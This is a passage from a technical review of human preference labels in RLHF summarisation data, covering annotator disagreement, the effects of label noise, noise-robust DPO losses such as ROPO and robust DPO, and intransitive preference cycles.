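| High coverage of the post | 0.0395 | Minimal coverage | 0.0130 | 75% |
| Longest quarter of summaries | 0.0335 | Shortest quarter | 0.0139 | 71% |

The strongest feature, at 0.0742, was that the summary served the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice. Containing a single invented fact was not among the ten most favoured or ten least favoured features, so annotators apparently tolerate one mistake if the rest of the summary is good. The four votes for the inaccurate summary of the wedding-dress post fit this explanation.

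These figures do not isolate the effect of each feature. Short summaries usually cover less of the post, for example, so annotators may dislike them for what they omit. In a manual check, GPT-4 was also wrong about invented facts 11% of the time and about focus 17% of the time. Preferences also depend on the kind of text. Annotators favoured long summaries more strongly for news articles than for Reddit posts, and off-focus facts mattered little there.

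The analysis pools all annotators, so it describes their average preferences and can't show whether one annotator cares more about accuracy and another about length.

### Differences between annotators

Annotators can differ in reliability or in taste, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a model for each case. If they differ only in reliability, they share one set of scores, and annotator k prefers A to B with probability

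σ(c_k (r_A − r_B)),

where c_k is larger for someone whose choices follow the shared scores more closely. With a gap of 0.8, an annotator with c = 2 chooses A 83% of the time and one with c = 0.5 chooses it 60% of the time. Both still favour A. If annotators differ in taste, each has their own scores, and two careful readers can consistently favour different summaries.

Differences in taste appear to be small in the TL;DR data. *LoRe* (2025) used labels from 40 of the annotators to compare a shared Bradley–Terry model with a personalised one that gives each annotator their own mix of a few common scoring functions. With 100 training labels from each of 20 annotators, the personalised model correctly predicted 65.6% of new choices and the shared model 60.0%. With 150 labels each, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%. The personalised model's advantage halved with the extra labels, so part of it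 probably came from making better use of a small sample.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, studied the five annotators who had labelled the most TL;DR comparisons. At least one annotator disagreed with the others on 49% of pairs, but each agreed with the majority on 81–87% of pairs. The researchers concluded that there was little to gain from personalisation on this dataset, and in their experiments most personalised methods did about as well as an ordinary reward model.

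Each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the 81–87% agreement figures. If all five annotators labelled every pair by tossing a coin, each would match the majority 69% of the time. If all five labelled every pair with the same taste and an independent 17% error rate, each would match it 84% of the time, in the middle of the observed range. The figures could therefore arise without any differences in taste, though they do not rule them out.

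The TL;DR annotators may also be unusually alike, because OpenAI's screening would have excluded some readers with different tastes. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) found much less agreement when six annotators compared 100 pairs of news summaries, each with one by a freelance writer and one by an OpenAI model. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 when they judged which summary contained more facts, but only 0.07 when they chose the one they preferred overall.

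The paper attributes the low agreement to stylistic taste, since the writers paraphrased and the model mostly copied from the article. But the two kinds of summary were equally popular overall, so the summaries in many pairs may have been close in quality. One annotator, who also wrote summaries for the study, paraphrased when writing but preferred the model's summaries in 57 of 100 pairs, which could easily be chance.

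### The interface and the task

The same annotators can agree less when the interface changes. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, worked with six trained annotators who had judged summaries for at least six months. When the annotators picked the best of five summaries in their usual interface, their average kappa was 0.59. In a new interface, it was 0.46. If all five options were equally popular, raw agreement would have dropped from about 67% to 57%.

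The researchers had expected the new interface to help. They had designed it with the annotators to make the texts easier to read, and it could highlight every occurrence of a chosen word in the article and the summaries. But at the same time they changed the task, asking annotators to decide how many good summaries to select and to rank them.

The study therefore can't show whether the interface or the ranking lowered agreement, because annotators never ranked summaries in the old interface or picked a single winner in the new one. The annotators were also unfamiliar with the new interface and used it on a different batch of documents. Lack of practice probably explains part of the drop, since kappa reached 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The highlighting tool may have mattered less. All six annotators said it was useful, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words.

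Stiennon and colleagues worried that their annotators' criteria might shift during the project. In most batches, they included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained only by imitation, and tracked how often annotators preferred each kind. These rates stayed roughly constant, so a large shift in the group's standards is unlikely, although changes in individual annotators could have cancelled each other out.

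### Diverging preferences in chat data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed breakdown of why annotators disagree, though its data come from general chat. It examines two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people compared responses to questions, creative requests and other prompts. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the team left out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

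The team read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause. The most common were:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
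| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a reader can nearly always find a stylistic reason for a disagreement. A reader can't tell from a response whether an annotator was inattentive or misclicked, and the taxonomy has no category for either. The "errors" in the table are mistakes by the chatbot that annotators may have missed or judged differently.

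These percentages also don't apply directly to summaries. TL;DR annotators compared short texts written for the same purpose, so formats differed little and refusals didn't arise. Length and style still varied, but within a much narrower range.

The study's experiments on reward models are more relevant because they tested the same Bradley–Terry loss that developers use for summaries. The reward models were about as confident on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs with high agreement. The model trained on majority labels from MultiPref gave its preferred response an average 80% chance of winning on divisive pairs and 79% on high-agreement pairs. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 72% and 75%.

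Using every annotator's label instead of the majority's made the MultiPref model less confident overall, but its confidence was still about the same on both kinds of pair (66% and 67%). A reward model has to generalise from other pairs, so if most annotators like detailed answers, it may confidently favour a detailed answer even where people disagree about how much detail they want.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well models could separate divisive pairs from the rest, using a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5. A new model that predicts both an average reward and a spread for each response scored 0.615 on MultiPref, compared with 0.458 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

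### Disagreement as error or as information

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises developers to correct mistakes and clarify their guidelines, but to record and study legitimate disagreement, which comes from the nature of the task. It places tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity, so the right approach depends on the task.

Disagreement in the TL;DR project can reasonably be treated as error, because Stiennon and colleagues defined their goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". By that standard, a careful annotator who cares more about brevity than the researchers do gives a wrong label, just as a careless one does. The researchers also resolved most of their own disagreements by talking them over.

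There is more reason to treat disagreement as information if the summariser is meant for many kinds of reader. Someone deciding whether to open a post may want broad coverage, while someone who will read only the summary may care more about accuracy. A majority label does not record this difference. The size of the majority is useful even if everyone has the same taste, because an 11–11 vote shows that either choice would do little harm by the annotators' own standards, while a 22–0 vote shows that one summary is clearly worse.

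Removing careless annotators would probably not eliminate the disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently people rated similar items in a dataset about harmful content and found that consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of bad annotators. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read chatbot responses before choosing one. Annotators often skipped the later parts, but those who read less did not disagree more. Disagreement was more common when they moved back and forth between the texts, which looks more like a sign of a hard choice than a lack of effort.

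For the TL;DR data, close pairs and inconsistent judgement probably explain more of the disagreement than lasting differences in taste, but the evidence is incomplete because Dong and colleagues had no repeated labels to measure each annotator's consistency. A developer could collect these by giving annotators some of the same comparisons again a few weeks later. Frequent changes in an annotator's choices would suggest close calls or carelessness, while stable choices that still differed between annotators would suggest differences in taste or a repeated misreading.

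## What wrong labels do to trained models, and losses that correct for them

Researchers can't vary the natural errors in the TL;DR labels, so they study the effects of wrong labels by adding errors of their own. In these experiments, moderate noise does limited harm, but the harm grows quickly as the noise rate approaches 50%. Researchers have also changed the DPO loss to make it less sensitive to wrong labels. These changes often help when labels are flipped at random, but they are less reliable when annotators tend to make the same mistake.

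### Adding noise to TL;DR labels

Gao and colleagues had a 770-million-parameter summariser write eight summaries of each post, which they grouped at random into four pairs. Their 11-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model, labelled one summary in each pair as better. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels and trained the summariser on the resulting data with DPO.

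The experiments compared three kinds of noise. Random noise flips every label with the same probability, like a misclick. Stochastic noise divides the gap between the two gold scores by a number γ and draws the label from the Bradley–Terry formula, so it mostly affects close pairs. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each score before comparing them, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

At the same noise rate, all three did about the same harm, measured by how often the gold model preferred the trained summariser's output to the starting model's. Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the summariser at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

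Later papers often quote only the steep part of this curve. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) both warn that 10% more noise can reduce performance by 30%. That warning does not apply to TL;DR if about 17% of its labels are wrong, as the agreement rates suggest.

A rough calculation explains why the curve gets steeper. Suppose each label counts as +1 or −1. Random flips at a rate ε multiply the average label by 1 − 2ε, but on close pairs they hardly change the variance of the labels. N labels then contain about as much information as N(1 − 2ε)² clean ones, which is 64% of N with 10% flips, 36% with 20%, 16% with 30% and 4% with 40%.

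If every halving of the data does about the same damage, raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% does slightly less damage than halving the data once. Raising it from 30% to 40% does as much damage as halving the data twice, and so does raising it from 40% to 45%.

The gold model, trained on imperfect human labels, also evaluated the results. If it had learned a bias from the annotators, such as a bias towards unnecessary length, a summariser that learned the same bias would have scored well. The curve therefore measures the harm from added noise, but not from errors the gold model already shares with the annotators.

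Some of the added noise also comes from pairs with similar gold scores, where the choice is close. The researchers needed γ = 0.9 to produce 20% noise and γ = 1.25 to produce 25%. At γ = 1, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and interpolation gives about 21% noise. So if annotators chose exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts from the gold scores, about a fifth of their labels would count as noisy even if nobody misclicked.

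### Accuracy and confidence

Reward models can keep most of their accuracy even when many labels are wrong. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four preference datasets, none of them for summarisation, and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of the labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their best accuracy.

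In the worst case, a model kept 79% of its best accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time at its best would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The flips had a clearer effect on confidence. As the noise rate rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Liang and colleagues derive the same effect for DPO. If a share p of clean labels favours summary A, and flips occur at a rate ε, the share that favours A in the noisy data is

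q = p + ε(1 − 2p).

If 20% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference for summary A becomes 74%. As long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, a majority for A remains a majority, so with enough data the model still ranks the two summaries correctly. Accuracy depends only on this ranking, so it changes very little.

Label noise can make a DPO summariser improve less even when a reward model trained on the same labels keeps its accuracy, because the size of the preference matters more in training the summariser. In DPO, the Bradley–Terry gap between two summaries equals β times the change in their relative log-probability from the starting model. Noise that lowers a preference from 90% to 74% shrinks the gap from 2.2 to 1.0, so this change is about half as large for that pair.

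### Selecting pairs by agreement

A developer could reduce noise by training only on pairs that annotators agree on. Gooding and Mansoor tested this with TL;DR comparisons that had more than one label. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs, one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with mixed agreement and one chosen at random. On 1,267 other pairs, the model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate, and the model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

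The low-agreement result is consistent with the noise experiments. If annotators split 11 to 11, half of them disagree with whichever label the developer chooses, so the pair gives a reward model almost no information about which summary is better. The label may not be a mistake, but it affects training much as a random label would.

The advantage of the mixture over high-agreement pairs alone is less certain. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model learns only superficial differences from easy pairs, so it needs some difficult ones too. But they chose the test pairs at random, so the test had a similar range of difficulty to the mixed training set, which may also explain the advantage.

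They also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. For coherence, the correlation was 0.54 with the mixed set and 0.35 with the high-agreement set. For factual consistency, it was 0.35 with the mixed set and 0.75 with the high-agreement set. The random set reached 0.69 for consistency, although its distribution of agreement was close to that of the mixed set. This large difference between two similar sets suggests that the correlations depend heavily on which 2,000 pairs are included.

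When the researchers used the reward models to train small summarisers, the mixed set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, so it only partly reflects what readers prefer.

Gao and colleagues tried a different filter that drops pairs with close gold-model scores. A threshold of 0.8, for example, keeps only pairs in which the higher-scoring summary has at least an 80% chance of winning under the gold model. This removed more than half of the data but still improved the summariser under stochastic and Gaussian noise, because both kinds of noise mostly affect close pairs. With stochastic noise at γ = 1, a pair whose scores differ by 0.4 has a 40% chance of a wrong label, compared with 12% for a pair whose scores differ by 2.

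The filter didn't help against random flips, which are as common on easy pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 0.99 made the results worse for every kind of noise because it left too little data. Gooding and Mansoor kept the number of pairs at 2,000, so a shortage of data cannot explain why their high-agreement set did worse than the mixture.

In practice, a developer has no gold model and would have to filter with an imperfect one. Gao and colleagues also tried stronger regularisation. They raised β, which keeps the summariser closer to its starting point, but this generally did not help. Raising the dropout rate, which randomly switches off more of the network during training, did significant harm.

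### Conservative and robust DPO

A developer can also keep all the pairs and change the loss. Let L(w, l) be the usual DPO loss when summary w has the winning label and l the losing one, and let ε be the assumed flip rate. Conservative DPO, which Xu and colleagues trace to a 2023 note by Mitchell, adds a small loss for the opposite label:

(1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w).

On a pair with a single label, ordinary DPO keeps widening the reward gap between the two summaries. Conservative DPO widens the gap only until the labelled winner's predicted probability reaches 1 − ε, and narrows it if it goes past that point. With ε = 0.17, the probability is 83%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6.

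Conservative DPO prevents overconfidence but does not correct for flipped labels. Suppose that 90% of clean labels favour summary A and 17% of all labels are then flipped. The observed share falls to 76%. Conservative DPO applies the same shrinkage again and trains the model towards a 67% preference for A, which is further from the original 90%.

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead:

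[(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

It is unbiased under random flips, which means that its average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. To see why, suppose the clean label favours w. With probability 1 − ε, the label is unchanged and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε, the label is flipped, and w and l change places in the expression. The average is therefore

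L(w, l) · [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) + L(l, w) · [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)] / (1 − 2ε).

The second term is zero. In the first, (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator and leaves L(w, l).

The correction makes each update larger and more variable. The scaling factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is about 1.5 for ε = 0.17 and 2.3 for ε = 0.28. At the first step of training, when the model gives each summary in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, a label changes the model 1.5 or 2.3 times as strongly as in ordinary DPO. This is also true of wrong labels, whose effects cancel out only on average. Most TL;DR pairs have a single label, so a wrong label can be offset only by labels on other pairs with similar features.

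On an isolated pair, robust DPO pushes the model harder than ordinary DPO does. The loss falls without limit as the gap widens, and even a label that the model predicts with near certainty continues to push it. On a scale where the largest push in ordinary DPO is 1, the push in robust DPO never falls below 0.26 for ε = 0.17 or 0.64 for ε = 0.28.

Setting ε too high can also give robust DPO a target that the model cannot reach. If the observed share for summary A is q, robust DPO trains the model towards a preference of (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). A developer who confuses the 28% disagreement rate with the flip rate might set ε to 0.28 when the true rate is 0.17. For the pair above, with an observed share of 76%, the target would then be about 110%. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, training would keep widening the gap between the two summaries.

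Even 0.17 may be too high for TL;DR, because that estimate includes close calls, which Bradley–Terry already allows for. If all the disagreement came from close calls, the correct value of ε would be 0. Like ordinary DPO, neither loss can represent a cycle of preferences.

### ROPO

Liang and colleagues wanted a loss that works without a known flip rate. Their method, ROPO, adds a second term to the DPO loss, equal to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. If the label is flipped, this term becomes p. Its average under random flips is

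(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp = ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − p).

Flipped labels rescale the average of ROPO's new loss term and add a constant, so the same model minimises it at any flip rate below 50%. But the term ignores how strong a preference is. It is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 100%, even if the majority is only 51%. ROPO therefore keeps some of the ordinary DPO loss, although the new term has 14 times as much weight in the main experiments.

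ROPO also removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss during training. The DPO loss is poorly suited to this because right and wrong labels on close pairs have similar losses. If 60% of clean labels favour summary A and 30% of labels are flipped, the best DPO model gives A a 54% chance of being preferred. Its loss is 0.62 if the label favours A and 0.78 if it favours B. In a test on TL;DR, flipped labels made up 34% of the highest-loss fifth of pairs under DPO and 60% under ROPO.

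To make up for the removed pairs, the model writes new summaries of the same posts. ROPO treats these as worse than the original summaries and adds the new pair with the lowest loss.

Liang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on TL;DR with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. The table gives the models' win rates.

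| Model | Loss | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Conservative DPO | 59.4% | 56.6% | 49.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Robust DPO | 62.4% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| Mistral-7B | ROPO | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | DPO | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Conservative DPO | 52.2% | 47.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Robust DPO | 54.8% | 49.0% | 46.0% |
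| Llama-2-7B | ROPO | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Conservative and robust DPO clearly helped the Llama model when label flips were added, but made little difference to the Mistral model. ROPO did much better than either, and its performance barely fell as noise increased.

ROPO also scored 16 to 22 points higher than DPO with no added flips, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the original data contain a lot of noise. But ROPO's new pairs teach the model to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own, and the test compares the model's summaries with ones from the same dataset. This could improve the score even if every label were correct.

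The team tested ROPO's parts separately with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, where the gains were much smaller. With 40% of the labels flipped, the new loss alone scored 3.7 points higher than DPO, and removing high-loss pairs added another 1.7 points. With no added flips, the new loss scored 1.4 points lower than DPO.

Later results for ROPO are mixed. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared it with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of chat data, model and benchmark. ROPO's win rate averaged 46.7% and was only 12.7% in one case. Models trained with ROPO on UltraFeedback did well, so its settings may not transfer easily to other datasets.

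### Flip rates that differ between pairs

The losses above assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. In December 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed a flipping-aware version of DPO that estimates a separate flip probability ε for each pair. Its loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

where p is again the probability of the labelled winner according to the model. The expression in brackets is the chance of seeing the recorded label after a possible flip. If ε is 0, this is ordinary DPO. If ε is 0.5, the pair has no effect, and if ε is higher, training favours the labelled loser.

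A small logistic regression estimates ε from the lengths of the two texts, how predictable they are to the model, and their implicit scores. Training alternates between this regression and the language model, after an initial period that gives the regression time to learn.

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the labelled winner. Losses that need a flip rate use ε = 0.17, and ROPO uses its main setting. ROPO's overall scale is arbitrary, so only the pattern across its row can be compared with the other rows.

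| Loss | Winner's predicted chance 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.73 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Robust DPO | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| ROPO | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

ROPO and flipping-aware DPO reduce the effect of labels that strongly contradict the model, while under the other losses these labels have the largest effect. Reducing their effect helps when the labels are wrong but slows learning when they are right.

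Xu and colleagues tested their loss on chat data, with label flips that depended on features of each pair. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the new loss beat its starting model 68.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for both ordinary and conservative DPO and 55.9% for robust DPO. The test favours the new loss because the researchers generated the flips with the same kind of logistic regression that the loss uses to estimate them, although they gave the estimator only the length features.

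With no added label flips, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with the new loss identified the preferred response 73% of the time, compared with 68% for one trained with DPO. The responses it wrote were no better, with a win rate of 66.9% compared with 67.0% for the DPO model.

Labels alone do not determine a pair's flip rate. If 60% of labels favour summary A, the clean preference could be 60% with no flips, or 90% with a flip rate of 37.5%. The method relies on its chosen features to distinguish these cases. TL;DR annotators tend to favour longer summaries, so a regression based on length could count some of that real preference as error.

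### Learning how much weight to give each label

In July 2026, Qu and colleagues proposed a method that changes how much each label counts. Suppose 90% of clean labels favour summary A and 20% of labels are flipped, so 74% of the noisy labels favour A. Training can recover the original 90% if labels for A receive about 3.2 times the weight of labels for B. In practice the true preference is unknown, so they train a small network to choose the weights from the model's implicit scores.

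To train this network without clean labels, they translate a post from English into Chinese and back, which changes its wording slightly. The summariser should prefer the same summary for both versions, so the network learns weights that make the summariser's preferences more consistent. This check cannot catch a mistake that the summariser makes with both versions.

They tested the method on TL;DR with Llama-2-7B. GPT-5.1 compared the trained model's summaries of 800 posts with those of an ordinary DPO model trained on the same flipped labels. The table gives win rates against the ordinary DPO model, counting each tie as half a win. Dr.DPO is an earlier method that gives less weight to labels with a high loss. The "fixed weight" is the model's own probability that the label is right.

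| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 73.8% | 76.3% | 74.8% |
| Fixed weight | 72.1% | 76.5% | 68.3% |
| Dr.DPO | 72.2% | 75.9% | 68.3% |
| Robust DPO | 66.4% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 39.1% | 37.8% | 42.6% |

With 20% or 30% of labels flipped, the learned weights were hardly better than the fixed weight, which needs no second network. The differences were within about 2 points, and each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The learned weights had a clearer advantage at 40%. The method's theory allows the flip rate to vary between pairs, but the experiments used only random flips.

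Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO here, but it did better in Liang and colleagues' experiments with the same base model after they flipped some of the labels. The amount of training may explain the difference. Qu's team made only one pass through the data and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Ordinary DPO may not have had time to become overconfident, in which case a loss that restrains the model would mostly slow its learning.

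### Reversed labels and ties

PLC-DPO, which Cho, Ahn and Yun published in August 2026, also allows for pairs with no clear winner. It gives each label three weights: "correct", "flipped" and "tie". Most of the weight goes to "correct" if the model's preference strongly matches the label, and to "flipped" if it strongly contradicts the label. The "correct" part of the loss is ordinary DPO, the "flipped" part is DPO with the label reversed, and the "tie" part discourages a large gap between the two responses. Training starts with ordinary DPO and introduces the corrections later, because the model's early preferences are unreliable.

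A tie option could be useful for close TL;DR pairs, such as the one that split 22 annotators evenly, but the researchers tested PLC-DPO only on chat data. When they replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO beat a DPO model trained on the same data 68.5% of the time. It also gave the tie option slightly more weight on pairs where human annotators had disagreed, with an average of 0.090 compared with 0.081 on unanimous pairs, but a difference this small would not be much use for identifying individual ties.

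The method can reinforce its own mistakes, since it uses the model's current preferences to decide which labels to reverse. Cho and colleagues still found its "flipped" weight informative. With 20% of labels flipped, it was higher for a randomly chosen flipped label than for a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Some methods that cope well with random label flips fail when the errors follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue data and flipped labels to favour shorter responses. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels, Dr.DPO identified the preferred response less often than ordinary DPO did.

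A likely reason is that length-dependent errors are consistent with one another. A randomly flipped label usually contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs, so its loss is high and Dr.DPO gives it less weight. But if many wrong labels favour short responses, the model can learn to prefer them. Correct labels that favour longer responses then have a high loss, and Dr.DPO reduces their weight instead.

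The researchers' own method held up better. It makes a small change to the model's parameters that lowers the average gap between preferred and rejected responses, then gives less weight to the pairs whose gap shrinks most. But the weights only weakly separated wrong labels from correct ones. In a test where 20% of labels were flipped at random, the flipped share was 30% in the lowest-weighted fifth and 17% in the highest-weighted fifth.

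Patterned errors are a realistic concern for TL;DR because annotators who share a bias will produce them. If most annotators choose longer summaries even when the extra text adds nothing, their labels look the same as labels from people who want more detail. No loss can separate these cases using the labels alone, so a developer needs other evidence, such as the test with edited summaries that revealed the reward model's bias towards length.

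## How three summaries come to be ranked in a circle

A cycle can arise only when people judge the three pairs of summaries separately, whether one annotator judges them all or several annotators share them. An annotator who sorts the summaries from best to worst can't produce a cycle, because the order A, B, C puts A above C, and a cycle would also need C above A. Picking the best of several texts, as annotators did in the 2019 OpenAI project, can't produce one either, because each answer only places one winner above the rest.

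Scores can't reproduce a cycle, but they can reproduce any preferences that are transitive and cover every pair. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) applies this theorem from measurement theory to people who judge computer-generated text. Each summary can be scored by the number of other summaries it beats. For the ranking A, B, C, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. In a cycle, each summary beats one other, so all three score 1 and the scores predict none of the choices.

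Amidei suggests that annotation software could use transitivity to save work. After an annotator chooses A over B and B over C, the software would infer A over C and skip the third question. The data would then contain no cycles, but the developer would never learn if the annotator would have chosen C over A.

### Errors and near-ties

Suppose an annotator's true order is A, B, C, and they get each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the others. There are two ways to produce a cycle:

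- Only the label between A and C is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)².
- The labels between A and B and between B and C are both wrong, but the one between A and C is right, which has probability e²(1 − e).

Adding these gives

P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

At the 17% error rate estimated earlier for TL;DR, about 14% of triples are cycles. Pure guessing gives 25%, because two of the eight possible label patterns are cycles. At the estimated rate, 43% of triples contain at least one wrong label, but only a third of those are cycles, and the rest still look consistent.

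Two annotators who each err at rate e disagree on 2e(1 − e) of pairs. The expected cycle rate is e(1 − e), half the disagreement rate, so the 28% disagreement in the TL;DR data gives the same 14%.

This shortcut assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Under Bradley–Terry, annotators make fewer mistakes between A and C, which are furthest apart. If the scores of neighbouring summaries differ by 0.8, the label goes against the true order 31% of the time for each neighbouring pair and 17% of the time for A and C. The cycle rate is then 16%, compared with 19% if the average error rate applied to all three pairs. For any Bradley–Terry scores, the cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, with a probability of 8% each way in this example. Equal errors of 17% would instead produce 12% in one direction and 2% in the other.

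Near-ties raise the cycle rate because annotators have to choose a winner even when they see no real difference. If all three summaries are almost equally good, every label is close to a coin toss and the rate approaches 25%. The rate is much lower when only one pair is close. If A and B are tied but each beats C 95% of the time, about 5% of triples are cycles, because a cycle also requires an annotator to choose C by mistake. Cycles from this cause should therefore be most common among several similar summaries sampled from the same model.

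Annotators often disagree about whether there is a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of language model answers and could call a tie. In 63% of the disagreements between two people, one called a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed well (average kappa 0.68). Without the tie option, many of those ties would probably have become arbitrary preference labels.

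When people repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they made the same choice in 74% of the cases where they had first called a response "much better", but in only 59% where they had called it "slightly better". If random errors caused all the changes, the expected cycle rates would be roughly 13% and 21%. These figures are probably too high, since some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

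A tie option would remove many arbitrary choices but would not guarantee transitivity. A reader may notice no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet clearly prefer A to C because the small differences add up. With ties allowed, there are 27 answer patterns for three summaries, and Amidei counts only 13 of them as transitive.

### Conflicting criteria in one person

An annotator can also produce a cycle without making any mistake. Suppose three summaries of a post have these features:

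| Summary | Points covered | Factual errors | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 24 |

Three summaries, A, B and C, are compared on coverage, accuracy and brevity. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C for coverage; B, C, A for accuracy; and C, A, B for brevity. An annotator who always chooses the summary that is better on two of the three criteria prefers A to B for coverage and brevity, B to C for coverage and accuracy, and C to A for accuracy and brevity.

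The cycle arises because the annotator counts the criteria on which each summary is better but ignores by how much. An annotator who instead gave each summary a weighted total, as in the earlier wedding dress example, could not produce a cycle, because the totals put the summaries in a single order.

In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain cycles in human preferences as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. The classic experiments behind this idea come from economics and psychology, and none of them used summaries.

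May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that theories that give each option a single value cannot describe many people's preferences, even approximately. In his experiment, which Fishburn describes in *Nontransitive Preferences*, 62 college students compared three hypothetical marriage partners:

- X was very intelligent, plain and well off.
- Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor.
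- Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich.

X is better than Y on two of the three attributes, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Seventeen students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and the other 45 had transitive preferences. Nobody produced the opposite cycle, although guessing would have made the two cycles equally likely. Errors could still explain some of the 17 if students made more mistakes on one pair than on the others. Fishburn sees no need for such an explanation, because he thinks reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings.

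In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) showed that two criteria are enough to produce a circular ranking. His example was an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores are close, the employer ignores the difference and hires the more experienced one.

An annotator could treat accuracy in the same way. Suppose A has two errors and covers six points, B has one error and covers four, and C has no errors and covers two. The annotator ignores a difference of one error, since they may have miscounted, and chooses the summary with better coverage. They therefore prefer A to B and B to C. But A has two more errors than C, which is too many to ignore, so they prefer C to A.

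To test whether people behave like this, Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to see. From 18 students, he selected eight who seemed to follow the rule in a preliminary session. These eight then chose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

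One student chose the higher payoff in 75–85% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Tversky counted a student as preferring a gamble if they chose it more than half the time. By this definition, six of the eight students had intransitive preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five of them.

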